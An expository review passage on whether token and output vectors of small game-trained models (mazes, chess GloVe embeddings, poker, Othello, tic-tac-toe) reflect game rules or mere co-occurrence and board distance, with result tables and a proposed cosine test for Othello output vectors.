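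The model might have learned this just from which tokens appear near each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that it could not have, because they shuffled the list of connections, but shuffling keeps the two cells of each connection together, and these are always neighbours. The paths also list neighbouring cells one after another. The model was trained to predict every token in the text, including the second cell of each connection, so learning which cells are neighbours would directly improve its predictions. Comparing the input vectors with vectors made from counts of nearby tokens would show how much of the pattern those counts leave unexplained.

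*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) turns mazes into text the same way, with a unique token for every position. Each position can also be the next step of a path, so such a model has an output vector for it too, and one could measure whether the output vectors follow the grid as well.

### Chess moves that group without a chess player

The clearest warning about similar vectors comes from chess. In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) wanted to simplify large games by merging moves with similar purposes. They gave every move in standard notation its own token and applied GloVe, an older method for making word vectors, to a large collection of human expert games.

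GloVe counts how often two tokens occur near each other, in this case within ten moves. It then gives each token i a vector w(i) and a second vector c(i), and adjusts them so that

w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + b′(j) ≈ log(count of i and j together),

where b(i) and b′(j) are single numbers that absorb how common each token is. GloVe does not keep track of the board or choose moves. It cannot see the letters in a move's name either, so "Bxb5" and "Nxb5" are as unrelated at the start as any other two tokens.

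Kim and Sandholm picked three moves and listed the seven nearest neighbours of each. In the notation, x means a capture, + means a check, and =Q means a pawn becomes a queen.

| Move | Seven nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| exd8=Q | exd8=Q+, Rcxd8, exf8=Q+, Rbxd8, exf8=N+, exf8=R+, cxd8=Q |
| Qf7+ | Qg8+, Qg6+, Qe6+, Qg7+, Qf8+, Qf5+, Qd7+ |
| Bxb5 | Nxb5, cxb5, axb5, Nb5, Qxb5, Bxb5+, Bb5 |

All the neighbours of exd8=Q are captures on the last row, and five of them are promotions. The neighbours of Qf7+ are all queen checks without a capture. The neighbours of Bxb5 are all moves to b5.

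Counts were enough to produce these groups, which look like the work of someone who understands chess. When one player captures a piece on b5, the other may recapture with a knight, a bishop or a pawn. Only one of these replies can be played, but they all tend to follow the same kinds of moves.

The neighbours of Bxb5 also don't reflect how a bishop moves. Four of the seven are captures on b5 by other pieces or pawns, which follow different rules. The vectors reflect the situations in which players choose a move more than the rules that make it legal.

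The three examples were not chosen at random, and Kim and Sandholm give no chance baseline for them, although so many shared properties would be hard to get by accident. They also obtained vectors from embedding models by OpenAI and Google. Their vectors grouped moves similarly, but this is less surprising because both models have access to the characters in a move's name.

A poker experiment in the same paper shows that counts can also reflect something closer to a rule. The simplified game has 256 cards, numbered 0 to 255, and the higher card wins. Kim and Sandholm simulated a billion hands played with near-perfect strategies and trained GloVe on the records. The vectors nearest to the one for being dealt card 127 were all for cards between 119 and 126. Cards of similar strength lead to similar betting, so the counts reflect the order of the cards.

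### Orderly vectors and broken rules

Vectors can be orderly even in a model that often breaks the rules. In the maze experiments, Ivanitskiy and colleagues let two models write whole paths through 6×6 mazes and checked whether the paths crossed any walls:

| Model | Mazes | Reached the target | Crossed no walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Without forks | 87.1% | 54.3% |
| Small | With forks | 94.5% | 37.5% |
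| Large | With forks | 99.2% | 84.0% |

The small model, whose input vectors follow the grid, trained only on mazes without forks. In the mazes with forks, at least 57% of its paths reached the target by going through a wall.

The walls differ from maze to maze, but the input vectors stay the same. The vectors can therefore represent that two cells are neighbours, but the model has to work out from each new list whether there is a wall between them. In the large model, linear probes could read the walls of the whole maze from the residual stream at layer 2. In the small model, an attention head in layer 5 attended to cells one open step away from the current position.

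Yuan and Søgaard's results contain a similar mismatch. They fed the same Othello games to pairs of models, learned a linear map from one model's last-layer states to the other's, and measured the cosines between the mapped states. The average cosine was 0.93 for GPT-2 and BART. For BART and Mistral, it was 0.97 when the map was learned without information about which states corresponded. Yuan and Søgaard take such values as evidence that language models learn to represent the board in similar ways.

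But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 random games. Their top choice was illegal in 27% of cases for GPT-2, 32% for BART and 34% for Mistral. After training on the full set of almost 24 million games, all three had error rates below 0.1%. Two models can therefore have closely matching internal states while both still often choose illegal moves.

#### A bag of heuristics

Even an Othello model that nearly always picks a legal move may not have learned the rules in a general form. In 2024, researchers in a training programme analysed the original Othello model, which has eight layers and was trained on random games. Their best guess was that it reconstructs the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules of thumb that each cover a small part of the board.

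One neuron in an early layer becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the model towards treating the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The neuron also works only for these squares, whereas a general rule about captures would apply equally to the row below.

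Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a set of patterns for a single square almost perfectly. Those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered about 75% of all possible patterns.

When the researchers ablated such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move fell by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, ablation raised it by 15%, so those neurons normally lower the move's logit. The researchers suggest that this helps the model spread its probability evenly over all legal moves, as the random training games require.

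This division of labour may make Othello's output vectors less likely to share directions than Sudoku's. In the Sudoku model, one neuron can raise the logits of all nine placements in a cell. A pattern on the Othello board makes only one square legal, so a neuron that detects it needs to affect only one logit. However, the researchers selected neurons whose patterns all belonged to a single move, so they would have missed any that act on several moves.

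They did find neurons that respond to the number of moves played so far, regardless of which moves those were. Corner and edge squares are rarely legal early in a game and often legal late. A neuron that tracks the number of moves could raise the logits of all these squares with one vector. This would give them similar output vectors because they tend to become legal at similar times, even when they are far apart on the board.

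*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports what it calls mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. It describes attention heads that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, and disproves one theory of how the neurons compute captures. But it tested only a very specific set of rules, so its results don't address much of the heuristics account.

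#### The same board by another route

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a model follows a consistent set of rules, but they do not examine its vectors. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, with the same player to move, a consistent model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should distinguish them by which continuations are legal after each.

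They applied these tests to two Othello models from Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games did well on both, but the one trained on championship games did not. When they replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, the model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the other failed immediately.

The championship model probably relies on sequences that strong players often choose. Random games contain far more unusual positions, so rules that work only in familiar openings would be less useful to a model trained on them. The two models have the same 60 move tokens, so it is natural to compare their output tables. If both tables matched the board equally well, orderly output vectors would be weak evidence that a model had learned reliable rules.

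Vafa and colleagues found a related gap in large language models that solved seating puzzles. The models often answered correctly when the clues determined every seat, but none had a recall above 0.60 at distinguishing sets of clues that led to different situations.

Even the model trained on random games makes illegal moves when it plays for longer. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, which corresponds to about one illegal move in 500. The model's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves, but sampling sometimes selects low-probability moves.

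#### Directions for broken rules

Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise illegal moves after they had been played. They distinguished moves to occupied squares, moves that captured nothing, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. A probe at layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, so the model's vectors at that layer contain information about whether a move broke the rules.

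The angles between these probe directions are weaker evidence than they seem. The "legal" and "illegal" directions have a cosine of −0.83, but the two probes were trained to make almost the same distinction with opposite signs. The directions for the three kinds of illegal move all have negative cosines with each other. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a move can belong to only one kind, but they had centred the four probe vectors (legal and the three kinds of illegal move). Centring alone gives four vectors of equal length an average cosine of −1/3.

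These probe directions leave open whether the output vectors of the 60 squares are organised by the rules.

### Tic-tac-toe, where the rules treat squares almost alike

A model could follow the rules of tic-tac-toe perfectly and still have no noticeable groups among its output vectors. This could happen if each of the nine squares has one token and both players choose their moves at random. A move is legal if its square is empty and the game has not ended. If players always filled the whole board, swapping any two squares would not change which games were legal. All 36 pairs of output vectors would then have the same cosine on average, which is −0.125 after centring if the vectors have equal lengths.

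The only reason some pairs differ is that play stops when someone has three in a row. Counting positions after five moves gives an idea of how much this matters. The first player's three marks and the second player's two can be placed in 1,260 ways. The first player has already won in 120 of these, so play continues in the other 1,140, which are all equally likely under random play.

The middle squares of the top and bottom edges share a line through the centre, and both are empty in 180 of the 1,140 positions. The middle squares of the top and left edges share no line, and both are empty in 186. Under the theory of Zhao and colleagues, which derives output vectors from the tokens that can come next, these counts give cosines of about −0.14 for the first pair and −0.12 for the second.

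So the lines that decide the game would barely affect the output vectors. Two squares on the same line would be slightly less similar, though one might expect them to be more similar. If a trained model had clearly similar vectors for the four corners, the similarity would more likely come from strategy in its training games, such as a preference for opening in a corner.

### Telling board distance apart from rules

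In Othello and mazes, squares that are close together are also connected by the rules, so similar vectors for neighbours could reflect either. The results differ in how well they separate the two:

| Vectors | What the pattern follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of the 6×6 Othello model, compared with probe directions | The discs that make a move legal | Images only, from one model |
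| Square vectors in the probe of Lee and colleagues | Distance on the board | Board positions alone explain part of it |
| Othello embeddings of Yuan and Søgaard | Adjacent squares | Two examples, and an unspecified kind of vector |
| Probe directions of Cao and colleagues | Legal and illegal moves | Centring produces some of the negative cosines |
| Chess vectors of Kim and Sandholm | Destination, captures, promotions and checks | No playing model involved |
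| Maze input vectors of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Distance on the grid | Neighbouring cells appear together in the text |

Only the 6×6 Othello model connects output vectors with the conditions for a legal move, and it also suggests a test. Suppose that each output vector is a sum of perpendicular parts: one for its own square being empty, one for an opponent's disc on each of the eight adjacent squares, and one for the player's own disc on each of the eight squares two steps away in a straight line. These are the shortest patterns that make a move legal. If the parts for "the opponent has D3" and "the player has D3" are exact opposites and all parts have the same length, squares far enough from the edge would have these cosines:

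| Position of the two squares | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent in a row or column | C3 and D3 | 0.12 |
| Adjacent on a diagonal | C4 and D3 | −0.24 |
| Two apart in a row or column | C3 and E3 | 0.41 |
| Two apart on a diagonal | C3 and E5 | 0.18 |

Under this assumption, C3 and E3 are more alike than C3 and D3, even though they are further apart. A move to either C3 or E3 can use an opponent's disc on D2, D3 or D4, and the player's own disc on C1, C5, E1 or E5. C4 and D3 are diagonally adjacent, but moves to them often need discs of opposite colours. For example, an opponent's disc on C5 could help make C4 legal, whereas D3 would need the player's own disc on B5, B3 or another square two steps away.

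The exact cosines depend on how much weight the squares two steps away receive, but with any weight, the vectors for diagonal neighbours should be less alike than those for squares two apart in a row. A table organised by distance would have the opposite order, because diagonal neighbours are closer together. The trained Othello model is publicly available, so anyone could check which order its 60 output vectors follow.
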